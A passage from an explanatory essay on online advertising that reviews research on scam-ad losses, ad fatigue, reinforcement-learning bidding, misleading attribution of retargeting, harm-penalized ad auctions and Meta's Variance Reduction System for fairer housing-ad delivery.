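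Only some of these scams began with an ad. More than 40% of the people who reported losing money said they lost it on a product they had ordered after seeing an ad. Most of those buyers received nothing. Investment scams caused the largest losses, $1.1 billion, and often began with an ad or an ordinary post. Romance scams, which typically rely on fake profiles and private messages, made up another $298 million of the total.

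Most victims never complain to the authorities, so the true losses are probably much higher. In one study that the FTC cites, only 4.8% of people who had experienced mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The number of reports can also rise because more people decide to complain.

The figures give some reason to doubt that online scams are mainly a problem for older people. In every age group under 80, people lost more money to scams that began on social media than to scams that began any other way. Scams that began on social media made up 40% of loss reports from people aged 18 to 29, but 14% from those aged 80 and over, who more often lost money through phone calls. These shares partly reflect how much each age group uses social media, and they don't show which group is most likely to fall for a given ad.

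### Did Apple's tracking limits reduce fraud?

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. By March 2022, about 83% of users had not agreed. Android phones had no such change, so Apple's policy offers a way to test whether fraud falls when companies share less data about people.

Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, compared US zip codes with different shares of iPhone users from January 2019 to June 2022. They counted complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that handles problems with banks, lenders and credit reports. In simplified form, their model is

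expected complaints = exp(effect of the area + effect of the county in that month + β × iPhone share × after)

"After" is 0 before Apple's change and 1 from May 2021. The area effect accounts for lasting differences between neighbourhoods, such as wealth, and the county effect accounts for local events in a given month. β is negative if complaints fell more in areas with more iPhones. The researchers' results imply a β of about −0.6. For example, two zip codes in the same county might each have had 100 complaints a year before the change, one with 40% iPhone users and the other with 50%. If the first still had 100 complaints afterwards, the second would be expected to have about 94.

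In the August 2025 version of the paper, a 10-point higher iPhone share is associated with 6.1% fewer complaints. The figure in an earlier version was 3.21%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so the estimated effect depends on how the researchers analysed the data. Areas with many iPhones and areas with few had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it more plausible that the change caused the difference.

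Bian and colleagues also studied the 2017 repeal of US rules, not yet in force, that would have restricted how internet providers share customers' data. Financial fraud then rose in areas whose providers had poor data practices. The researchers estimate that Apple's limits reduced consumers' fraud losses by about $274 million a year.

This is good evidence that collecting and sharing less personal data can reduce fraud, but we can learn little from it about ad delivery. The fall in complaints was concentrated in crimes that depend on stolen personal data, such as identity theft and account takeovers. A fake shop on Instagram doesn't need stolen data, because customers enter their card details themselves.

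Reported losses from scams that began on social media kept rising after Apple's change, from $261 million in 2020 to $789 million in 2021 and $1.2 billion in 2022. They might have risen faster without it. But the change only restricted how apps could track people's activity elsewhere, so Facebook can still record which of its users click on a scam ad.

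## When does repeated exposure stop serving the consumer?

An honest ad for a useful product can still become a nuisance by its tenth showing. A woman may learn from the first showing that a nearby shop repairs bicycles. The second may reach her when she is less distracted, and a third, a month later, may remind her just as her brakes begin to squeak. By then she knows about the shop and learns nothing from further showings.

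Goldstein (2015) reports that the longer an ad stays on screen in a single showing, the more likely people are to remember it, but that each extra second adds less. Meanwhile, annoyance can keep growing. Conick's *Retargeted Ads Work* cites a survey by two marketing companies about ads that follow people who have already looked at a product. Respondents often reported becoming irritated or angry after seeing such ads more than four times. Survey answers are weak evidence of how much people mind, but the pattern is plausible.

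The table uses invented numbers to show what happens when an ad becomes less useful and more annoying with repetition. An advertiser repeatedly shows the same ad to 1,000 people. Each round of 1,000 impressions costs $4, each additional sale earns the advertiser $20, and each additional buyer gains $8.

| Showing | Additional sales | Advertiser's profit | Buyers' gain | Annoyance to all viewers | Net effect on consumers |
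|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | $76 | $32 | $2 | +$30 |
| 2nd | 2 | $36 | $16 | $4 | +$12 |
| 3rd | 1 | $16 | $8 | $6 | +$2 |
| 4th | 0.5 | $6 | $4 | $8 | −$4 |
| 5th | 0.25 | $1 | $2 | $10 | −$8 |
| 6th | 0.125 | −$1.50 | $1 | $12 | −$11 |

Consumers as a group do best if the ad stops after three showings, but the advertiser profits from five. If the pattern continued to eight showings, consumers would be worse off than if the ad had never run.

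### Putting a price on annoyance

Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, in *The Cost of Annoying Ads*, measured how much ads annoyed people by how much extra pay they needed to put up with them. They hired 1,223 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to sort emails into categories. Participants earned 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 cents per email and could stop whenever they liked. Beside each email they saw two annoying ads, two inoffensive ads or a blank space. Other people had rated the ads beforehand, and those rated annoying often had fast animation or bizarre pictures.

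Participants got through 25% more emails with no ads than with annoying ads, and 19% more with inoffensive ads. At the middle rate of pay, removing the annoying ads kept people working for another 12.68 emails on average. Raising the pay by 0.2 cents kept them for another 16.58. The annoying ads therefore cost

0.2 × 12.68 ÷ 16.58 = 0.153 cents per email

or $1.53 per 1,000 emails viewed. Replacing them with inoffensive ads was worth $1.15.

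The inoffensive ads did not drive away significantly more people than blank space did. These ads came from a pool of ten, so a typical participant, who saw 25 emails, saw each ad about five times. A few repetitions of an inoffensive ad may therefore do little harm, at least during a short task. Goldstein and colleagues warn that their figures apply best where leaving is easy.

A website also loses revenue when annoyed visitors open fewer pages. Goldstein, Suri and colleagues conclude in *The Economic and Cognitive Costs of Annoying Display Advertisements* that annoying ads can plausibly cost a website more than they earn.

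### Show the ad now or wait?

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because each showing changes what the next one is worth. The state records how often and how recently a person has seen the ad. The action is to show the ad or withhold it, and the reward is the person's later response minus the cost of the impression. With t opportunities left and an exposure history s, the best achievable total is

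V(t, s) = max { response now − cost + V(t−1, history after showing), V(t−1, history after waiting) }

Suppose an impression costs 2 cents. Before that cost, it brings in an expected profit of 3 cents if the viewer saw the ad at the previous opportunity and 10 cents otherwise. Over three opportunities, a one-step learner shows the ad every time, because even a repeat impression earns 1 cent after costs. Its total is 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 cents. A learner that plans ahead skips the second opportunity and earns 8 + 0 + 8 = 16 cents, and the viewer sees one ad fewer.

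In *A pragmatic policy learning approach to account for users' fatigue*, Heymann, Chan-Renous and Gilotte (2024) call the one-step learner's loss the "cost of impatience". They compare it to two auctions on the same day, each for a ticket worth $100, when a person can redeem only one ticket. A bidder who expects to make $30 in the afternoon auction should bid no more than $70 in the morning. Bidding software often counts past impressions when it predicts a click, so it assigns a lower value to a tired viewer. But it usually doesn't account for how winning now will reduce her value later.

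Heymann and colleagues tested a remedy at Criteo, a French advertising company. They first randomly varied bids across users and found that an extra euro bought less value from people who had already seen many ads. They then raised bids for users who had seen few ads and lowered them for those who had seen many, by at most 20%. In a live test, value rose by about 0.7% and cost fell by about 1%. Criteo's measure of value counts all purchases that the company matches to its ads, including some that would have happened anyway.

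More ambitious systems exist mainly in simulation. *Improving Real-Time Bidding in Online Advertising Using Markov Decision Processes* (Sharma, 2023) mentions earlier work by Shanahan and Van den Poel that used a Markov decision process to find the frequency limit with the highest click-through rate. *Learning Personalized Ad Impact via Contextual Reinforcement Learning under Delayed Rewards* (Cheng, Zhao and Xu, 2025) allows an ad's effect to differ from person to person and to build up or wear off over time. The state contains the time since a customer last saw the ad and the time between the last two showings, and can also include the total number of showings. The action is a bid, and a bid of zero means the advertiser skips the auction. The reward is the value of purchases, including delayed ones, minus the price paid for the ad.

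Cheng and colleagues prove that their learner's total loss from not knowing the best policy grows with the square root of the number of customers, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many customers, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the loss per customer falls to about a tenth. They confirmed this in simulations but did not test the learner on real customers.

Patard, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *DynamAuction*, built a simulator to test how much planning is worth. After one showing, the chance that the next one leads to a purchase is multiplied by

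1 − 0.9 × e^(−gap)

where the gap is in units of the average time between auctions. A gap of one unit leaves 67% of the ad's effect and a gap of three leaves 96%. The penalty for showing two ads close together lasts for the rest of the campaign.

Across 1,000 simulated campaigns, software that bid what each impression was immediately worth earned an average of 2.82. Software that simulated future auctions before each bid earned 4.33. Always bidding 40% of the estimated immediate value earned 3.68. Three standard RL methods that use neural networks earned less than that, between 0.71 and 2.97. Patard and colleagues chose a setting in which planning matters, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about real campaigns. But the poor results for standard RL may help explain why advertisers still rely on simpler rules, such as the even spacing and fixed limits that *Ads that Stick* (2025) lists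 among the usual methods.

Planning doesn't always mean fewer ads. If early showings make later ones more effective, a planning learner will show more ads at the start.

### Twelve campaigns and one person

If 12 advertisers each set a frequency cap of three showings a day, a person can still see 36 ads a day without any campaign exceeding its cap.

Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that Pandora, a US music service, handles the repetition of individual ads separately from the total amount of advertising. Advertisers' contracts limit how often a listener hears a particular ad, while Pandora decides how many breaks there are and how many ads fit into each. If no suitable ad is available, the listener hears more music. Pandora fills more of its ad slots in December, when advertisers' demand is high, than in January. The cap on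 each ad therefore protects listeners from advertising in general only when advertisers are scarce.

The learners described above don't solve this problem, because their states contain only their own advertiser's past impressions. Even if a learner's state included every ad, its advertiser would have little reason to limit impressions. Suppose 1,000 more impressions earn an advertiser and a platform $5 between them, but tire people enough to reduce the value of later ads by $8. If only $1 of that loss falls on the advertiser's own later ads, the advertiser will go ahead. A platform that carries half of the later ads counts at most $4 of the loss, so it will go ahead too. The companies together lose a net $3, and viewers are also annoyed.

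Google found evidence of this kind of spillover in its search ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how users learn to ignore ads (ads blindness) or to pay more attention to them (ads sightedness). This learning is hard to measure because changing the ads also affects clicks directly. Google therefore showed one group of users different ads for about three months, then showed that group and a comparison group identical ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned.

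To track users' learning as it happened, Google added another group, chosen afresh each day, that received the new ads for only that day. These users saw the same ads as the long-term group but had no time to get used to them. In ten such studies, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that whether people became more or less willing to click on ads depended on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before, measured by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they led to. An advertiser with a misleading ad thus makes people less willing to click on other advertisers' ads, and bears little of the resulting loss.

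Google sells all the ads on its results page, so it loses much more than any one advertiser when repeated exposure makes people click less. In 2011 it changed its auction to account for an ad's long-term effect on users, and over two years it cut the number of search ads on phones by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on Google's search ads, report that this was good for both users and the business. But their measure can't detect people who dislike the ads and still click as often as before.

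### Pandora's 21 months

The largest test of how people react to the number of ads took place on Pandora from June 2014 to April 2016 and covered almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to a large control group or to one of nine groups, which combined three, four or six ad breaks an hour with one, one and a half or two ads per break. Because many slots went unfilled, the group with the fewest scheduled ads heard 2.7 an hour and the group with the most heard 5.0.

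In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1% (95% confidence interval 1.9% to 2.3%). The relationship was nearly linear, with no sign of a threshold beyond which listeners suddenly left. About 40% of the decline came from people who no longer listened at all, 42% from people who listened on fewer days and 18% from people who listened for less time on the days they listened.

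These effects took 12 to 15 months to develop fully. Goli and colleagues calculate that a test lasting a month or two could have underestimated them by a factor of three. Software that learns from short experiments could have the same problem. For example, *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a 66-day experiment with about five million users and one to six ads per search. If those users adjust as slowly as Pandora's listeners, the test would capture only about a third of the long-run effect on how much they use the service.

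Even the long-run drop in listening gives a platform only a weak reason to limit ads. The control group heard 3.6 ads an hour, so one more is an increase of 28%. If listening falls by 2%, people still hear about 25% more ads in total. Calling the reason weak assumes that advertisers buy the extra slots and that each ad works as well as before. Google's results on ads blindness give some reason to doubt the second assumption. If a platform waits for people to leave before it cuts ads, most of the annoyance will already have happened.

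More ads led more listeners to subscribe to Pandora's ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month, so a platform can sell subscriptions by annoying people with ads. Those who subscribed may be better off than they would be with the extra ads, but worse off than they were before Pandora added them.

A later experiment, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, varied the number of ads shown to more than seven million users over 18 months and used machine learning to estimate how different users responded. According to Goli and colleagues, moving ads from some listeners to others could raise subscription profits without reducing ad profits, but might leave consumers worse off. A reinforcement learning system rewarded for subscriptions could learn to show more ads to the people most likely to pay to avoid them.

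### The customer who was coming back anyway

Retargeting means showing ads to people who have already looked at a product. It is the form of repeated advertising most familiar to consumers, and the one whose recorded results can be most misleading.

Suppose a shoe shop shows an ad to 1,000 people who have looked at a pair of trainers on its website, and 50 of them buy. It withholds the ad from another 1,000 such people, the holdout group, and 46 of them buy. The shop runs the same test on people who have never visited its website. Its attribution rule credits the ad with every purchase by someone who saw it.

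| | Looked at the trainers before | Never visited the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers per 1,000 shown the ad | 50 | 12 |
| Buyers per 1,000 held out | 46 | 2 |
| Additional sales | 4 | 10 |
| Spending | $200 | $200 |
| Recorded cost per sale | $4 | $16.67 |
| Cost per additional sale | $50 | $20 |

Retargeting looks four times as good as advertising to new people when judged by recorded cost, but it is two and a half times as expensive per incremental sale, meaning a sale that would not have happened without the ad. A learner rewarded for a low recorded cost will move the budget to retargeting and keep showing ads to people who were going to buy anyway. Those 46 buyers learn nothing from the ad about a product they had already decided on, and the 950 people who don't buy keep seeing ads for trainers across the internet.

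The same error can remove the natural stopping point for repetition. In the first table, the advertiser stopped after five showings because additional sales had fallen almost to zero. Suppose that after each showing, one more person in 1,000 makes a purchase they would have made anyway. The campaign then records at least $20 of profit from every further round, against a cost of $4, so the learner never sees a reason in the records to stop.

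Sahni, Narayanan and Kalyanam tested real retargeting ads with BuildDirect, an online seller of home-improvement products. Among people who had viewed a product page and left, the ads increased the number who returned to the website within four weeks by nearly 15%, according to Stanford GSB's *With “Retargeted” Advertising, Sooner Is Better Than Later*. For every 1,000 people who would have returned without the ads, about 1,150 returned with them, so about 87% of the returning visitors would have come back anyway.

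Ads in the first week did more than ads in later weeks, and about a third of the first week's effect came on the first day. This is odd if the ads work as reminders, because people are least likely to have forgotten a product on the day they looked at it. The researchers suggest that the ads may instead keep competitors away, perhaps by taking up space where a rival could have advertised. If so, BuildDirect benefits partly because shoppers compare less, which is not obviously good for the shoppers.

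They also found that ads in the second week had a larger effect on people who had seen ads in the first. A learner that plans ahead could therefore have a sound commercial reason to keep showing ads for at least two weeks, even though each week's ads have less effect than the last.

### Why better data don't fix the records

An advertiser without a holdout might try to correct its records by comparing people who saw an ad with similar people who didn't. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested this method on 663 Facebook experiments where the true effect was already known from random assignment. The comparisons used more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's estimates of how likely the user was to respond.

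In the experiments, ads increased purchases by a median of 5%. The better of the two statistical methods estimated this median at 24%, and the other at 64%. If 105 of the people who saw a campaign's ad bought the product, these figures would mean that the ad caused 5, 20 or 41 of the purchases.

The methods fail because Facebook's delivery system picks people who are likely to buy, using details of each auction that it doesn't keep for later analysis. Two people may look the same in the saved data even though the auction details favored showing the ad to only one of them. The errors were worse for retargeting than for campaigns aimed at new customers. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and Bhargava, 2023), an earlier study of 15 Facebook experiments, found that the estimated effect on purchases was wrong by a factor of three in half of them.

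Last-click attribution, the usual industry measure, is even simpler. It credits an ad with a purchase if the buyer clicked on it within, say, the previous seven days and clicked on no other ad afterwards. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared it with 2,226 experiments at Meta. It explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in additional conversions per dollar, while a model trained on the results of other experiments explained 88%. On whether a campaign had cleared a set target, last-click attribution disagreed with the experiment in 12–20% of cases, and the model did so in 8–12%. Last-click figures are therefore better for deciding whether to continue a campaign than for comparing campaigns, and a reinforcement learner constantly has to compare options.

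Search ads have the same problem. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports experiments at eBay in which ads shown to people who had searched for the company's name had no measurable short-term benefit. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine already intends to go there. Ads on other searches did bring in new and occasional customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whose purchases the ads didn't affect, and the average return was negative. Conventional estimates had put the returns several times too high.

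Attribution can also credit an ad with too little. A person may see an ad on Instagram and buy the product in a shop a week later without the platform recording the sale. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that a holdout avoids this error as well, because it compares all of the two groups' purchases, wherever they are made.

Holdouts need a lot of people. In the example with the trainers, the gap between 50 and 46 buyers could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 45,000 people in each group, and it would lose the sales the ads would have made in the group that didn't see them. The recorded cost per sale is available within days and costs nothing extra, so it is tempting to use it as the reward for software that has to learn quickly.

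Rewarding software for additional sales instead would spare many people ads for things they were about to buy. But it would still allow the fourth and fifth showings in the first table, which are profitable but leave consumers worse off.

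## How can an ad system be built to protect consumers?

Even software rewarded only for additional sales would deceive or pester people when doing so increased those sales. To prevent this, engineers can change the reward, set limits on the results, remove some of the software's options or withhold some of its data. Outsiders can also check what the system does.

| Where the remedy acts | Example | Harm it addresses | How it can fail | Who pays first |
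|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Subtract a charge for each buyer who regrets a purchase | Misleading ads | Some buyers never learn that an ad misled them | The platform and advertisers with poor ads |
| Constraints | Cap the ads each person sees, across all campaigns | Pestering | One person may use several devices or accounts | The platform, which sells fewer impressions |
| Permitted actions | Block claims that the product data don't support | Invented features, false deadlines | The product data may be false | Advertisers, who have to supply the facts |
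| Data | Keep health or ethnicity out of the models | Steering by sensitive traits | Other data stand in for the trait | Advertisers, whose ads reach fewer likely buyers |
| Outside checks | Verify advertisers, audit ad delivery | Fraud, discrimination | Auditors may see only what the platform gives them | The platform, or whoever funds the audit |

### A price on harm

One way to protect consumers is to give the software a constrained problem:

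maximise expected performance, subject to expected harm ≤ limit

Performance could be the value of impressions to advertisers, and harm could be the share of viewers who hide an ad. The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price. The software then ranks ads by

score = expected performance − λ × expected harm

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of harm. After each round, the software adjusts it:

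new λ = max{0, old λ + step × (measured harm − limit)}

The penalty for harm rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it, much as a bidding controller raises bids when a campaign underspends.

Take an auction between two ads. Ad A is worth 10 cents per impression to its advertiser, and 2% of viewers hide it. Ad B is worth 9 cents, and 0.2% hide it. With λ in cents per hide, they tie when

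10 − 0.02λ = 9 − 0.002λ

which gives a λ of about 56 cents. Ad A wins at any lower price. At $1 per hide, A scores 8 cents and B scores 8.8, so B wins and 1 cent of advertiser value is lost. Over 1,000 such impressions, that is $10 of value in exchange for 18 fewer hides.

The platform bears part of this cost. In a second-price auction with no charge for hides, A wins and pays 9 cents, which is B's bid. With hides priced at $1, B wins and pays 8.2 cents, the bid at which it would tie with A. The platform earns 0.8 cents less, A's advertiser loses a profit of 1 cent, and B's advertiser gains 0.8 cents. A platform concerned mainly with this quarter's revenue therefore has a reason to set a low price on hides.

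Under a limit on average harm, a few people can also bear most of the harm, as with the deceptive ads in the Facebook panel. Engineers can deal with this by setting a separate limit, with its own λ, for each person or group.

Meta's quality score already roughly penalizes ads that users hide. *Certified Boost Design for Quality-Aware Auto-Bidding* (2025) studies a similar addition to the auction score. It found no positive correlation between commercial value and user experience in data from a large ad platform, so ranking ads by commercial value alone won't reliably produce a good experience. *A Joint Auction Framework with Externalities and Adaptation* (2025) uses a single adjustable number to balance revenue and user experience, in an auction where advertisers still do best by bidding what an ad is worth to them.

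### Hides miss the worst ads

A fake investment ad now enters the auction. It is worth 12 cents per impression to the fraudster, and only 0.1% of viewers hide it. It beats both other ads at any price on hides, because it has the highest value and the lowest hide rate. People who believe the ad have no reason to hide it or complain at the time, so hides and complaints are also proxies, and they are least reliable when deception succeeds.

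If one impression in 5,000 leads to a loss of $500, the expected loss is 10 cents per impression. Subtracting that from the score of the ad for the fake investment leaves about 2 cents, so the ad loses the auction. But the platform has to estimate the loss before many people have paid, and the best evidence arrives later.

| Measure | Delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Days or weeks | Buyers who don't bother, products that fail later, sellers who refuse to pay |
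| Later surveys | Weeks or months, as the platform chooses | People who don't answer or still don't know they were misled |
| Fraud reports | Until the victim realises, which may take months | Most cases, since few victims complain to the authorities |
| Long-run holdouts | Months, or more than a year | Differences between individual ads, because a holdout tests a whole policy |

Surveys are the most flexible of these measures, but they need a lot of buyers. In the earlier example of two ads for one product, the accurate ad misled 5% of its buyers and the exaggerated one misled 15%. A platform would need about 140 answers for each ad to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If one buyer in ten answers and three impressions in 1,000 lead to a purchase, that takes about 470,000 impressions per ad, which few small campaigns get.

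A platform could instead combine buyers' answers from many campaigns and train a model on them to predict regret, just as it predicts clicks. The prediction would be available during the auction. Asking buyers factual questions, such as whether their blender crushes ice, would help because people can be satisfied with a product whose faults they haven't yet found.

A system that optimises against predicted regret will also favour ads whose regret the model underestimates. Long-run holdouts can catch this if the platform uses them to set λ, the penalty on harm, instead of to choose ads. It could assign users at random to different values of λ for a year, then compare their refunds, losses and wellbeing. The platform would still use predictions to choose each ad, but the comparison would show whether the penalty was high enough.

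### What happened when Pinterest changed the reward

Pinterest has tested how much it costs to reward an ad system for more than revenue. It ranks ads by estimated revenue plus a weighted sum of predicted clicks and purchases, which it treats as value to the user. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an RL system that chooses, for each ad request, the weights and the minimum revenue an ad must bring. The system learned from at most 0.5% of requests, on which Pinterest chose these settings at random from 1,000 combinations. Like Pinterest's bidder, it optimizes only the immediate reward.

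In live tests, the team trained the system on different rewards and compared each version with weights that people had set by hand.

| Reward | Revenue | Rate of clicks longer than 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus the same user term for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Revenue plus a user term adjusted to the type of campaign | −0.16% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

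The 0.16% fall in revenue was not statistically significant. At face value, adding the adjusted user term cost about 0.4 percentage points of revenue compared with pursuing revenue alone. Careful design made a large difference, since the badly fitted term cost about four times as much.

The test provides less evidence about welfare, because Pinterest's "user value" consists only of clicks, longer clicks and conversions, all of which a misleading ad can increase. Yang and colleagues leave longer-term rewards to future work.

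*Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (2026) comes closer to testing satisfaction. It reports a month-long worldwide test of a satisfaction signal in the software that arranges an online shop's search pages. One version weighted the parts of the page by clicks, and the other by a measure of satisfaction that didn't come from clicks. With the click-based weights, revenue rose by 0.04% but long-term revenue fell by 0.001%. With the satisfaction-based weights, revenue rose by 0.05% and long-term revenue rose by 0.005%.

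These effects are tiny, and a one-month test can presumably only forecast long-term revenue. The test also concerned page layout, not an ad auction. Still, it shows that taking satisfaction into account need not cost money.

Rewarding incremental effect addresses a different problem, the ads that follow people who were about to buy anyway. *Incrementality Bidding via Reinforcement Learning Under Mixed and Delayed Rewards* develops an RL method that learns the effect of showing an ad while it bids. The loss from not knowing these effects in advance grows at most in proportion to

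H² × √T

ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of rounds in a bidding sequence and T is the number of sequences. The loss per sequence therefore falls as sequences accumulate, but doubling the rounds in each one can quadruple the total loss, which suggests that long campaigns are harder to learn. Advertisers would pay for the learning, because finding out what happens without an ad means sometimes not showing it.

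### Limits that a high bid can't override

With a price on harm, an ad can always win if its advertiser pays enough. Some limits should hold at any bid.

One way to protect consumers is to cap the total number of ads each person sees across all campaigns. The software would need a count of every ad the person has seen, including those from other advertisers. A cap that covered several platforms would also require them to share data about individuals, so people would give up some privacy in exchange for fewer ads.

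*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* reports an experiment that indicates how much revenue a search platform would lose by showing fewer ads. Revenue per user was 43% higher with six ads per search than with one. The second ad raised it by 16% but the sixth by only 3%, so removing the sixth would cost about 3% of revenue. Total conversions, including those from unpaid search results, fell as the number of ads rose, and people used the search less. The experiment may have been too short to show how much people's use would recover if they saw fewer ads.

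Companies often enforce such limits through guardrail metrics, measures that a change must not worsen by more than a set amount. *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings* (2026), a paper on sponsored listings in online shopping, allows a new ad format to take some impressions from an older one if the guardrail metrics stay within their limits and the net effect is positive. A guardrail protects consumers only if its metric reflects their interests.

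Checking an ad's claims before it runs can stop many of the invented claims described earlier. The advertiser supplies a list of product facts, such as materials, price and the date a sale ends. Software then splits each generated ad into claims and looks for a fact that supports each one. If the product data doesn't list silicone, the watch case ad can't mention it. A countdown has to use the sale's real end date, so it can't restart for each viewer.

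An ad should run only if it passes this check. The check should not be just one part of a reward, as accuracy is for Kuaishou's scripts.

The checker will also make mistakes, and a bandit can increase the harm they do. If ten of 500 versions contain a false claim and the checker catches nine, the bandit may give the remaining one most of the impressions because it sells best. A person should therefore check the most-shown versions again, which is manageable because a few versions usually get most of the impressions. Neither check will catch lies in the advertiser's product data.

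Verifying advertisers makes such lies riskier, because a banned fraudster can't easily return under a new name. The US-English version of Meta's *Financial and Insurance Products and Services* states that financial advertisers "are required" to verify their identity and show any official authorisation they need. The British-English version, *Financial and insurance products and services*, states that they "may be required" to do so. When only some countries make verification compulsory, as Taiwan and Singapore did, scam ads can move to other countries, so a rule that protects consumers in one place can expose consumers elsewhere to more scams.

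User controls limit an ad system when the software has to obey them. Instagram lets people choose whether it uses activity data from its ad partners, and its "Why you're seeing this ad" feature describes whom the advertiser wanted to reach. Someone trying to stop gambling would benefit more from a switch that keeps every casino ad out of the auction. If the switch only lowered the estimated action rate, a casino could still win the auction with a high enough bid. Even a strict control requires the person at risk to know it exists and turn it on before they are next tempted to gamble.

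### Why removing sensitive traits isn't enough

Meta restricts how advertisers can target ads for housing, jobs and financial services. According to Meta's developer page *Ads and Commerce*, these ads generally have to include all genders and ages 18 to 65+, and the area they cover can't be too small. Meta widened the financial category from credit to all financial products and services in January 2025 (*2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, 2025). It had also planned to restrict the use of uploaded customer lists for these ads in the US, but dropped the plan, according to its *Version 22.0*.

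Removing demographic options stops advertisers from using them to discriminate, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) notes, but it doesn't prevent the skewed delivery described earlier.

Removing traits from the models doesn't solve the problem either, because other data can stand in for them. Facebook once offered a tool called Special Audiences, which found people similar to an advertiser's customers without using demographic features. Bogen, Rieke and Masuga, in *How algorithmic decision tools impact consumer welfare*, cite an experiment showing that the tool's results could still reflect demographic biases. In the earlier casino example, if engineers removed the data on late-night use and betting tips, a large model could still combine a dozen weaker signs of a gambling problem.

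A more direct approach is to measure who sees an ad and correct the result. The trade-off is that someone has to know or estimate the trait that the system should ignore.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

In June 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit in which the US Department of Justice accused it of discrimination in housing ads. As part of the settlement, it built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which uses RL to bring an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible audience. Variance here means

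½ × Σ over groups |share of eligible audience − share of impressions|

Each group's share of the eligible audience gives more weight to people who see more ads of any kind. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience and get 60% of the impressions, they are 10 points over their share and men are 10 points under, so the variance is ½ × (10 + 10) = 10%. Meta uses the gender people report and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It adds random noise to the counts to protect people's privacy.

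*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the system. Its state combines a summary of a person's activity, which leaves out race and gender, with a record of which groups the ad has under-served so far. Its action is to raise the bid or leave it alone, or, in a stronger version, to raise or lower it. The reward rises with each impression for an under-served group and falls with each one for an over-served group. One program handles gender and another handles race, and the system raises a bid only when both select that action.

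The raised bid would have put a housing ad at the top of about 40% of past auctions. The program doesn't need to plan ahead, because changing a bid doesn't affect who opens the app next. In a two-week live test, the stronger version cut the number of ads with more than 10% variance by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The version that only raised bids cut it by 54% and 30%.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) confirmed that Meta met its targets from May to August 2024. Among housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, 95.1% had a variance of at most 10% for sex, above the target of 91.7%. For estimated race, the figure was 85.5%, above the target of 81.0%. With the Justice Department's consent, Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it. Guidehouse worked from grouped data that Meta supplied.

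Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested Meta's Variance Reduction System (VRS) from outside the company. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things like hair products, golf and university courses, and declared one ad in each pair a housing ad, which switched the VRS on for that ad. In all 18 relevant pairs, variance by race was above 10% for the ad without the VRS and below 10% for the ad with it.

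That result is partly circular, because the researchers couldn't see the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads with the VRS on. The raw audience figures are more convincing. Without the system, 60–65% of impressions of the hair product ad went to Black users, compared with 43–44% when it ran as a housing ad.

Meta has voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads. When the researchers declared the same hair product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55–60% of impressions still went to Black users. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests the voluntary version is weaker.

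The official targets also allow poor results. They count impressions instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as having no variance by gender. They also count a small ad the same as a large one. In a sample of political ads, Imana and colleagues found that leaving out the largest 19% would exclude 79% of all impressions. They say the rules allow this but don't show that Meta did it. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes measuring the number of people reached and giving independent auditors enough data to check.

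The system is designed not to use race or gender when it adjusts a bid. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that, if the system works, the effect is the same as if it had used them directly. Leaving them out may satisfy a rule about which data the system can use, but people looking for a flat will care more about whether they see the ad.

Court oversight ran until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. There seems to be no public record of whether Meta has kept the system running to the same standard since.

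### What safeguards cost, and whom

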